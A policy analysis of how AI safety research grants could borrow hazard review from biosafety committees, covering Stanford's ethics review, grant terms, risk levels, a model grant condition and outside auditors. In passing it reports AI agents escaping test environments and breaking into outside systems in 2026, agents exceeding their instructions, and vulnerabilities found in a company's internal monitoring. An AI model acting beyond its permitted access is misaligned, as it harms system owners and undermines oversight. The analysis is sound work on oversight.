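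The founders added the second part because early applicants had tended to name a risk and then argue it was unlikely. Others had written about risks to participants in their experiments, which were the review board's responsibility.

The review then had five steps:

1. Stanford HAI judged the proposals on their merits and sent the panel only those it wanted to fund.
2. At least two panel members read each proposal, one who knew the field and one from a complementary discipline. Each wrote comments and rated their concern from 1 to 5.
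3. The panel met to discuss the proposals that worried its members most, and decided which applicants had to respond.
4. All applicants received the comments. Those who had to respond discussed changes with the panel's chairs, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The panel sent its recommendation to Stanford HAI, which made the final decision.

The panel's members came from nine disciplines, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. Applicants did not see the scores or the names of the people who wrote the first comments. This protected members from the pressure that Zach Adelman had faced as a junior chair at Virginia Tech. But everyone on the panel worked for the university. A biosafety committee must include community members, and Bernstein and colleagues call their absence from the panel an obvious limitation.

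#### What the panel changed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the seed projects (29 per cent), and three of those ten went through more than one round. It eventually supported every proposal. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the range of people involved in the research, dual use, and who was represented in the data.

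One of the large projects was to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, whose data would train the tutors, and whether a system that learned to keep students enrolled might neglect those most likely to drop out. While the design could still change, the researchers agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, test them with diverse groups of students, and consult experts in educational equity.

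The panel accepted much less from a team developing sensors to detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that employers or repressive governments could use the sensors for surveillance, but their statement offered no concrete safeguards. After a meeting and a further exchange, they promised that every paper from the project would describe the privacy protections and explain why they mattered. That might influence other engineers, but it would not stop a company from copying the sensor without the protections.

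In a third project, researchers who wanted to analyse satellite images for environmental purposes acknowledged that authoritarian states might use their models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had the resources to build their own. Panel members replied that acknowledging the risk did nothing by itself to reduce it. They suggested further work but did not require a response. In both surveillance cases, the panel correctly identified the risk of misuse but had few ways to reduce it, short of recommending against the grant.

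#### The survey and its limits

The founders surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants, and 23 replied. Of these, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67 per cent of those whom the panel had asked to respond. Everyone who replied was willing to go through the review again. In later interviews covering 15 projects, researchers asked for more structured help with thinking through the risks.

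These results are encouraging for a new requirement that could have caused resentment, but they are weaker evidence that the research became safer. If the review had influenced none of the projects whose researchers did not reply, the share of projects influenced would fall to about 40 per cent. The survey also left out the six large grants, all of which had needed further discussion. And researchers who made a small change that reduced no risk could truthfully report that the review had influenced their design.

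The study had no control group and did not measure the researchers' attitudes before the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate the review's effect from what the researchers would have done anyway. A few participants had applied to the programme because it included the review, so the sample may have leaned towards people who already liked the idea. The review's founders were also evaluating it themselves, although they brought in outside researchers to conduct the interviews and kept a co-author who supervised some of the participants away from the raw data.

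#### The review since 2021

The review has continued well beyond its trial year. In a letter to the National Science Foundation, written with the review's organisers, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in AI-related funding, from over 250 researchers. The letter contains no new evidence on whether the review prevents harm. Stanford HAI's call for proposals the following year, *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*, still required a one-page statement for grants of up to $75,000.

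In the letter, the organisers classify the risks in each proposal and in the panel's comments. The most common were bias (80 per cent of Stanford HAI projects), deliberate misuse (61 per cent), worsening inequality (60 per cent), loss of privacy (45 per cent) and errors by the AI system (34 per cent). The common categories do not include tests that reach outside systems or advances in general capabilities. Stanford HAI funds all kinds of AI research, including medical and educational tools, so a panel that reviewed only AI safety projects would probably see a different mix of risks.

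One project the panel reviewed carried a serious risk of misuse. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and while writing their statement they realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They proposed to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, and the panel urged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and came back to the panel for help. The panel's organisers then began to develop a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A biosafety committee can usually turn to a federal manual, but these researchers found no established precautions they could simply adopt.

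The organisers acknowledge that a new review takes time and expertise. They advised the National Science Foundation to add one or two reviewers to its existing panels, which might take less time than creating a separate panel. But the funder and its advisers would then assess harm, rather than a body at the grantee's institution.

### What other funders and conferences ask

The National Science Foundation judges proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their intellectual merit. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme also asked applicants about impact. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that the funders' wording focuses on benefits to the public, so applicants have little incentive to mention possible harms. An applicant who discloses a serious risk could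 lose the grant to a competitor who doesn't. Stanford's review reduced this problem by looking only at proposals that had passed the merit review and by treating rejection as a last resort.

In Horizon 2020, the funder also ran a separate ethics review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how every applicant completed a checklist of ethical issues. The programme then had at least two independent experts screen the proposals it was considering for funding, and sometimes arranged a fuller assessment of serious or complex issues. In the European Research Council's part of the programme, council staff first decided whether proposals without obvious issues needed the full screening. The review covered research in every field. It is closer to the national panel in the July 2026 biology policy than to a biosafety committee, because the applicant's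 institution did not make the decision.

AI conferences also review ethics, but only after researchers have finished the work and submitted a paper, which is too late to prevent an accident during a test. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, accepted several papers on condition that their authors made changes and rejected one on ethical grounds. The organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. Conference review could stop researchers from publishing a dangerous method at the conference, but they could still post it online.

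### The terms of AI safety grants

The Alignment Project is one of the larger public programmes for AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs it with an international group of backers that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The fund totals more than £27 million, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* advertises grants of up to £1 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Applications are closed, and AISI does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026.

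The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI is part of, has published the standard agreement for projects it funds under the programme. The agreement does not require anyone to review a project's hazards, whether the grantee's institution, DSIT or a third party. It contains nothing about dual-use research, the containment of AI models under test or the release of dangerous results. Several general clauses could apply to a hazardous project.

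| What the agreement requires | How it could apply to a hazardous project |
|---|---|
| Recipients must obey the law, including export controls | Unauthorised access to someone's computers could be a breach |
| Recipients may not change the funded activities | A team could not add a riskier experiment on its own authority |
| Recipients must report at once anything that threatens the project or could damage DSIT's reputation | A test that reached outside systems would probably qualify |
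| DSIT reviews the grant, and recipients report on it, every month | DSIT could notice a problem early, if the reports covered it |
| Recipients must carry insurance and cover DSIT's losses from their actions | Recipients have a financial reason to be careful |
| DSIT may suspend, reduce or end a grant, and demand repayment | DSIT has a strong penalty once it finds a breach |

On paper, these powers give DSIT more contact with its grantees than NIH has with most of the laboratories its Guidelines cover. Monthly reviews could be especially useful, because the agreement makes an AISI research lead the manager of each grant. But the performance measures cover research progress, and almost every clause related to safety applies only after something has gone wrong. A team that connected a dangerous test to the internet by mistake would not break any specific rule about testing.

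Much of the agreement appears to come from a general template for British government grants, since it deals at length with subsidies, lobbying and bank details. The lack of a hazard clause may therefore reflect the template rather than a decision that AI safety research is harmless. Recipients must also follow a general code of conduct that the Cabinet Office published in 2018, so any relevant duties in that code would apply.

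Reviewers may also consider hazards informally when they choose projects. AISI says its initial screening covers eligibility and due diligence, and the full application includes a detailed research proposal. An AISI expert who read a reckless proposal could object to it without needing a clause in the agreement. For its separate Challenge Fund, AISI lets shortlisted applicants refine their proposals with its research staff, and later holds regular progress meetings with those it funds. These conversations may catch serious problems, but that depends on the particular expert, and there is no public record of what anyone asked.

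DSIT's agreement does not show whether other funders require a hazard review. Even within the Alignment Project, partners may use agreements with different conditions. Terms may also differ at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major philanthropic funder of AI safety work, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and at Schmidt Sciences.

### A proposal modelled on biosafety committees

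In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) proposed a system of local committees to review AI research, modeled mainly on biosafety committees. Jordan, then a public administration scholar at Virginia Tech, observed that many people had called for oversight of AI research but had not explained how a review board would work. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, for example, had suggested a Federal Robotics Commission. Jordan doubted that a single national body could handle the number and range of projects, and expected the first review to be local.

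Biosafety committees appealed to Jordan because they dealt with very uncertain science, sorted experiments by risk and could refer hard cases to a national body. Human-subjects boards had clearer ethical principles, but their vaguer risk categories could lead them to make very different demands of similar projects. The proposed AI committees would sort systems into four risk groups, like those for biological agents.

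| AI risk group | Possible effect on people or animals | Jordan's example | Usual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to decision-making or welfare | A game that adjusts to the player | Notice to the local committee before work begins |
| 2 | Limited harm if nobody takes preventive or corrective steps in time | Autocorrect that weakens people's grammar | Local approval, with federal advice on some studies involving volunteers |
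| 3 | Significant harm, so developers should prepare countermeasures alongside the system | A machine that bonds emotionally with people, as in the film *AI* | Local and federal review, with the federal committee sometimes only advising |
| 4 | Irreparable harm, with countermeasures still a distant prospect | A superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control | Local and federal review |

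Each committee would have at least seven members, including an expert in AI and one person with no tie to the institution. Institutions would give the government a formal assurance of compliance, and a public database would list the projects. The committee would judge the risk of harm from each project, but not its methods or the overall value of AI research. Jordan also suggested that one member should eventually represent the interests of AI systems, much as veterinarians do for animals on animal care committees.

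The risk groups fit the hazards of AI safety research poorly. They rank systems mainly by their effect on the people and animals that encounter them, and barely cover attacks on computers or the publication of dangerous methods. A cybersecurity test like Anthropic's might still go to the federal committee, because Jordan would refer some systems that operate in a "minimally controlled, networked" environment. But Anthropic believed its test environment was sealed, and an applicant with the same belief would have described the test as contained. Jordan's application form covers network access and cybersecurity measures, but this would have helped only if it had led someone to check the connection.

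Jordan modelled the federal part of the design on NIH's new national advisory committee and described that committee as an extra check on risky projects. But the committee could not review particular projects, so Jordan's version would resemble the old Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had removed from its Guidelines six months before the proposal appeared. Jordan recognised that Congress would have to authorise such a body.

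Jordan also listed failures of earlier review systems. Rigid procedures had delayed researchers and raised costs, powerful interests had captured committees, and some committees had lacked the money or authority to investigate. Researchers who thought the process unfair had sometimes evaded it. The proposal addresses part of this by matching the amount of review to the risk, but Jordan did not test it. Jordan also left open how to pay for the committees, suggesting only that planners study using the overhead that universities charge on grants or charging a fee for each review.

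## Whether the model would work for AI safety grantees

Jordan's 2019 design is the fullest published attempt to copy biosafety committees for AI, but other writers have borrowed parts of the idea. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) lists safety officers, training, outside audits and risk groups as practices machine-learning researchers could learn from, but leaves open how well each one works. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) prefers an international body that could require advance approval for high-risk AI research. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) uses human-subjects boards and animal care committees as partial models for overseeing research that might affect the welfare of AI systems. Evidence from practice is scarce, and *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024)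 found that none of the earlier proposals for AI review boards was based on observing one at work.

Nobody seems to have published a part-by-part test of whether AI safety funding could support delegated local review. The comparison, hazard scale, grant condition and risk figures below are therefore original analysis. Arguments from published work are attributed to their sources by name.

| What the model needs | Biology | AI safety funding | What is missing |
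|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | NIH support for recombinant work binds the whole institution | One very large funder and many smaller ones, each with its own terms | A common condition that covers all of a grantee's hazardous work |
| A host institution | Universities and hospitals with safety staff | Universities, small nonprofits and individuals | A committee that small grantees can share |
| A hazard scale | Four risk groups, four biosafety levels and a federal manual | Nothing agreed | Levels based on facts a reviewer can check |
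| Reviewers without a stake | Recusal and two unaffiliated members | Few experts, many with the same funders | Reviewers from outside the field |
| A public record | Minutes online since June 2025 | Some public lists of grants | Published decisions, with a delay for dangerous details |
| A sanction | NIH can restrict funding or take over approvals | Funders can withhold money but have few staff to inspect | Staged payments and spot checks |

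### Leverage and host institutions

Coefficient Giving could probably impose a condition on its grantees without other funders. Manifund, an online grants platform, estimates in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that Coefficient will give about $1 billion in 2026, more than half the combined total for the 13 funders in the bulletin's main table. Manifund warns that many of its figures are best guesses, and Coefficient's may include work on risks other than AI. Even so, few organisations in the field could easily do without Coefficient's money.

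A smaller funder has less leverage, because grantees often have several backers. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, named five principal supporters when it announced more than $30 million in commitments (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). If one of five funders required a review only of the project it paid for, the grantee could run its riskiest experiment on another funder's money, as in the dispute over Boston University's chimeric coronavirus. An AI safety funder could prevent this by applying its requirement to the whole institution, as the NIH Guidelines do. This may be the feature of the biosafety model most worth copying.

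Funders could add such a condition to their existing grant process. SFC, the company that handles grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, makes recipients sign terms and conditions with their award letter. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which Coefficient issued under its old name, offered roughly $40 million for technical research. It sought new ways to break AI models' safeguards and experiments with deliberately implanted flaws. Applicants sent a 300-word summary, and the funder invited the promising ones to submit a full plan. Payment depended on legal due diligence, but the steps in the call did not include a hazard review. Coefficient could add one at the full-plan stage, so that only invited applicants would have to go through it.

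Finding an institution to run the committee is harder. NIH can assume that a grantee has administrators, insurance and safety staff. Many AI safety grantees are tiny, and some are not legal entities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, required applicants to be charities or to have a charity as host. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a "receiving charity" for each project, and for the AI Futures Project this was a separate organisation, Epistea. Such a host can sign an agreement and account for the money, but it may have nobody who knows how to contain an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by operating a web browser).

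The smallest grantees could not each afford a committee. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, or about $7,200 each. One commercial biosafety company charged around $6,000 a year in 2022, so a committee at that price would use up most of an average BlueDot grant.

### A hazard scale and people to apply it

Reviewers of AI research have no equivalent of the federal biosafety manual, and tests of a model's behaviour are a poor substitute. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it was "very difficult" to make sure results meant much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, an AI evaluation researcher at Stanford, said evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex.

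A simple scale could therefore rank projects by what an agent can access and which safeguards the team has switched off. Reviewers can check those facts more easily than researchers' predictions about how a model will behave, and it would be unwise to rank projects mainly by such predictions.

| Level | Typical work | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A publicly available model with no outside connection, doing harmless tasks | Nobody; the team notifies the committee |
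| 2 | An agent that can reach only listed systems whose owners have agreed, or attack tools inside a sealed network | The committee |
| 3 | An agent on the open internet, or an unreleased model with its safeguards removed | The committee, then the funder's panel |

The scale covers accidents during research, as biosafety levels do, so reviewers would have to judge the dangers of publication separately. They would also have to revise the levels often, because a model that only its developer can use this year may have a freely downloadable equivalent next year. The hazards of tuberculosis, by contrast, change little from year to year.

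The people best able to apply such a scale often have a stake in the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has an advisory panel of outside organisations, and one of its four publicly named members, FAR.AI, is also a grantee of the fund. JueYan Zhang runs one AI safety fund and sits on an advisory board for another funder, Schmidt Sciences. Neither arrangement is improper, but both show how small the field is. If everyone with a shared funder had to withdraw, a committee might lose most of its experts.

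Some of the knowledge a committee needs comes from outside AI safety. A network engineer at a hospital, for example, can tell whether a test machine is connected to the internet and has a good sense of what an intruder could do to a hospital. People like this could fill several seats, leaving one or two for specialists in AI agents.

### Public records and sanctions

Grantees should find it easier than AI companies do to publish safety review decisions, because they usually have fewer trade secrets. Existing grant records would not be enough, because a list of grants would not show what precautions anyone had required. The records can also be incomplete: Manifund found that Coefficient's public database left out a $160 million grant announced in July 2026. A committee could publish its reasons but withhold the details of a working attack until the affected developer had fixed the flaw.

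Funders could sanction grantees by withholding later payments. Some funders already pay in instalments. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, for example, offers this for longer or larger projects, with later payments contingent on progress. A funder could make them contingent on safety conditions as well. Funders have much less leverage once they have paid. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant over the recipient's public statements, but an earlier grant to the same person had already been paid.

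AI safety funders would detect violations no better than NIH does, and possibly worse. Manifund estimates that Zhang's fund will give away $40 million in 2026 with about one full-time staff member, who could hardly inspect test environments as well. Several funders could share an inspector at little cost to each, and that person could compare practices across many grantees.

### A grant to test agents on the internet

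Suppose a nonprofit with five employees asks for $400,000 to study AI agents for a year. It would give the agents office tasks, such as booking travel and ordering supplies, and measure how often they exceed their instructions when a website blocks them. The project is fictional but realistic. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Illinois project on the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers.

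If NIH's rules applied, the nonprofit would need a committee of at least five, including two unaffiliated members. The other three would come from its own staff, all of whom work on the project and would have to withdraw. It would be left with two outsiders, who might know nothing about AI. A committee shared by several dozen grantees avoids this. The funder's condition could read:

> 1. This condition covers all the grantee's research with AI agents, whoever pays for it.
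> 2. The grantee may not begin level 2 or level 3 work, or move to a higher level, without written approval from the shared committee. Level 3 work also needs the funder's approval.
> 3. Before the first run, someone who does not work on the project must try every route out of the test environment and record the result.
> 4. During level 3 runs, a named person must watch the logs and be able to cut the connection.
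> 5. If an agent may have entered or damaged a system without permission, the grantee must stop the work, tell the committee and the funder within 24 hours, and tell the system's owner as soon as possible.
> 6. The funder will pay in three instalments. If the grantee breaks this condition, the funder may withhold an instalment, require its own approval for further work or end the grant. An accident that the grantee reports promptly is not in itself a breach.
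> 7. The committee will publish its decisions and a yearly summary of incidents.

Five members of the shared committee would review the case: a security engineer, a researcher who has tested agents, someone who runs a public website, and two people with no ties to AI safety or its funders. None could work for the nonprofit or the developer of the models under test, or compete for the same grant. The nonprofit would answer questions but have no vote.

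They would ask which sites the agent can reach and who has checked, whether it holds real passwords or a payment card, what its spending limit is, and whether it could email a stranger. They would also ask how, and how quickly, the team would find out if the agent broke into something. Clause 3 guards against the mistake behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents, which a written assurance from the team would not have caught.

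The committee would probably approve the project in stages. The team could begin with copies of websites on a sealed network, which is level 1, and then move to real sites whose owners had agreed, which is level 2. If the agents stayed within their instructions, the team could ask to use the open internet. That request would go to the funder's panel with the committee's opinion and the logs from the earlier stages. The panel might well conclude that the tests on consenting sites had already answered the research question. The panel would also see any case on which two committee members disagreed with the majority.

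Within 30 days of each decision, the committee would publish the level, the vote, the reasons and the conditions. It could wait, say, 90 days before publishing a method for defeating a model's safeguards, to give the developer time to fix them. If the method worked on a freely downloadable model, a delay would not be enough, and the committee would have to decide whether to publish the method at all.

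If each of the five members spent six hours on the case at $150 an hour, the review would cost $4,500, or about 1 per cent of the grant. The hours and rate are guesses, and the total leaves out the cost of running the committee. The review would do little for safety if nobody checked compliance, so the inspector should read the logs from a random sample of runs.

### Why many separate approvals add risk

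Delegation increases the number of committees that can make a mistake. Suppose n committees each review a dangerous project, and each wrongly approves it with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them refuse is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one approves is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 20 committees and an error rate of 5 per cent, that is 64 per cent.

A central body that rechecked every approval and caught 80 per cent of the errors would cut each committee's effective error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

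| Committees facing a dangerous project | Chance of at least one wrong approval | With a second review that catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% |

The figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate real risks, because nobody has measured how often biosafety or AI committees approve projects they should have refused. The risk depends on how many committees face a dangerous project, which may be far fewer than the number that exist.

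The risk also depends on whether the committees err independently. Real committees read the same guidance and recruit people with similar training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all 20 always err together, the chance of any wrong approval is 5 per cent regardless of the number of committees, but when it happens all 20 dangerous projects go ahead. The second review has to be independent of the committees too. If the central panel shared their blind spots and caught only half their errors, the chance of at least one wrong approval among 20 committees would be about 40 per cent instead of 18.

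The panel must also see the approvals, because committees cannot refer dangers they have missed. In the worked example, every level 3 approval therefore goes to the panel, even when the committee has no doubts.

#### Wrong refusals

Extra review also stops good research. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and local committees miss 5 per cent of the dangerous ones and approve all the safe ones. A second review then catches 80 per cent of the dangerous projects they missed but refuses 10 per cent of the safe ones. On average it would stop 0.4 dangerous projects and 99 safe ones, or about 250 safe projects for each dangerous one. This could still be worthwhile if it prevented an attack on a hospital, but not if it only prevented a spoiled dataset.

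Screening proposals first would mean fewer safe projects are refused. If the second review covered only a class of work in which one proposal in ten was dangerous, it would refuse about 23 safe projects for each dangerous one it stopped. A panel can lower that number further by asking for changes before it refuses a project, as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review did. In AI safety, refusing a safe project can itself leave people less safe, because the study might have found a fault that developers would otherwise have missed.

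#### The unilateralist's curse

A related problem arises when several people could each carry out the same project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes well-meaning people who each decide for themselves whether to take a step that would affect everyone. Their estimates of its value differ, and any one of them can take it, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. The group therefore acts more often than it should, even if nobody is careless. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone.

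The unilateralist's curse can also affect funders. If nine refuse a reckless project and the tenth pays for it, the project goes ahead. Some AI safety funding is designed to let individuals decide alone. According to Manifund, about 40 people serve as "Speculators" for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and each can approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. This lets one well-informed person back an unusual idea quickly, but it also gives a rejected applicant many more people to ask.

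The principle has a serious cost, because dissenters have often been right, and making them wait for their peers would have delayed a good deal of progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that the principle's own proponents concede that the historical record does not clearly support it. For grants, this is a reason not to require agreement on everything. It is a much weaker objection to a narrow rule that one optimistic funder may not put an AI agent on the open internet when another funder's reviewers have refused. Funders could apply that rule by sharing their level 3 refusals, with reasons, and agreeing to read them before deciding.

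### Other ways to organise the review

A committee at each grantee is only one option, and the alternatives fail in different ways.

| Who reviews | Main strength | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee at the grantee | Knows the staff and equipment | Needs colleagues who have no stake | Large universities |
| A committee shared by grantees | Spreads the cost and sees many similar projects | Members may compete for the same grants | Small nonprofits and individuals |
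| A panel run by the funder | Sees every application and controls the money | Has an interest in its own grantees' success | Second review of the riskiest work |
| A paid reviewer | Can work fast and keep professional staff | Wants to keep the customer | Technical checks, if the funder chooses and pays |
| An outside auditor or embedded evaluator | Can examine what an organisation does as well as what it proposes | Depends on access | Large AI developers |

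The closest existing thing to a shared or central panel is SFC's advisory panel, which includes FAR.AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that SFC may decline to handle a grant if it thinks the downside risks outweigh the benefits, and that it consults outside organisations where there is live debate. In 2026 SFC asked nine organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The panel weighs the general effects of a grant rather than the precautions in an experiment, and it cannot approve or veto anything. According to Manifund, earlier messages from SFC had wrongly suggested that it could. SFC's chief executive also acknowledged that the 2026 round had caused confusion and delay, and that some recommended applications had not gone ahead. A funder that wants a hazard panel should therefore decide, before applications open, who can refuse a project.

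Paid reviewers would have the same conflict of interest as commercial biosafety committees, but the funder can reduce it by choosing and paying the reviewer, who then has less reason to please the grantee. AI companies have no third party to do this, which has been one of the main difficulties with the evaluators they invited in during 2026.

#### Auditors and embedded evaluators in 2026

Published proposals for outside auditing are more demanding than current practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a company's whole organisation, with secure access to confidential information. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from the industry, and an "auditor of auditors" could revoke their accreditation. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, which rank how much confidence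 an audit deserves rather than how dangerous the work is. It places the best current practice at the lowest level and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

On 29 September 2026, six large AI companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, though no law backs the pledge. Two weeks later, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could challenge publicly. Other evaluators received less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

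OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other research groups for short projects with defined limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, may publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. He welcomes the work but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview.

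Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes AI companies' fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. Thieves can also target reviewers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A committee shared by dozens of AI safety grantees would hold many unpublished attack methods, so it would need proper security.

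Outside evaluators have found things that companies missed or overstated, which is the best evidence in their favour. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that a section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. By contrast, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to report its findings.

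Dependence on the company still has an effect. METR accepts no payment for assessing risk, but it takes free access and computing credit from developers. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships made it slower to contest redactions, and that it sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. Accenture has closer commercial ties to Anthropic, which pays it directly for evaluation and runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued against such arrangements in an open letter.

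A company can also refuse outside testing. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in June for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for an agency with power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A funder that makes access a condition of its grants has more leverage than these evaluators, because a grantee that refuses loses its funding.

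Existing state laws would not cover small organisations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, as Lawfare notes. The five-person nonprofit falls far below that. The threshold is sensible for laws about building the most powerful models, but a small team that rents access to one of those models can still let it act unchecked on the internet.

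### The case for and against local review

People who work beside an experiment know things that an application form won't include, such as who set up the network, whether that person has since left, and which shortcuts people usually take. A distant panel learns these things only if someone mentions them. Local reviewers can also answer quickly. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average, and a researcher with a ten-week project cannot wait three months for a central panel.

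Local review may also make researchers more careful before anyone else reads their plans. The Stanford team with the toxicity algorithm, for instance, spotted the danger while writing its own statement. If a colleague regularly asks what an agent can access, researchers may start to check without being asked. The evidence for this effect is weak. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* cites surveys in which people generally considered human-subjects boards useful and necessary, but these opinions do not show that the boards prevent harm.

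These advantages depend on the institution being fairly large. In a five-person nonprofit, a colleague who reviews the project also works on it and needs the same grant. Even universities with thousands of staff struggle to find outsiders willing to join their biosafety committees, and the pool of people who understand AI agents but have no ties to the field's few funders is much smaller. Small grantees could keep part of the benefit by naming one employee as a safety officer, who would check the equipment and report to the shared committee. The officer's job would still depend on the director, so the officer should be able to speak to the committee in private.

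Large universities are better placed to run their own committees because they already have compliance staff and people in other departments with no stake in the project. A funder could reasonably let them do so for level 2 work. The surveys of biosafety committees suggest that some of these committees would exist only on paper, so the funder should check that they meet.

However the committees were arranged, they would not cover developers that do not need the grants. NIH has the same problem with private biotechnology companies, but it matters more in AI, because private companies build the most capable models and run many of the riskiest tests on them. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a condition on AI safety grants would not have applied to either company.
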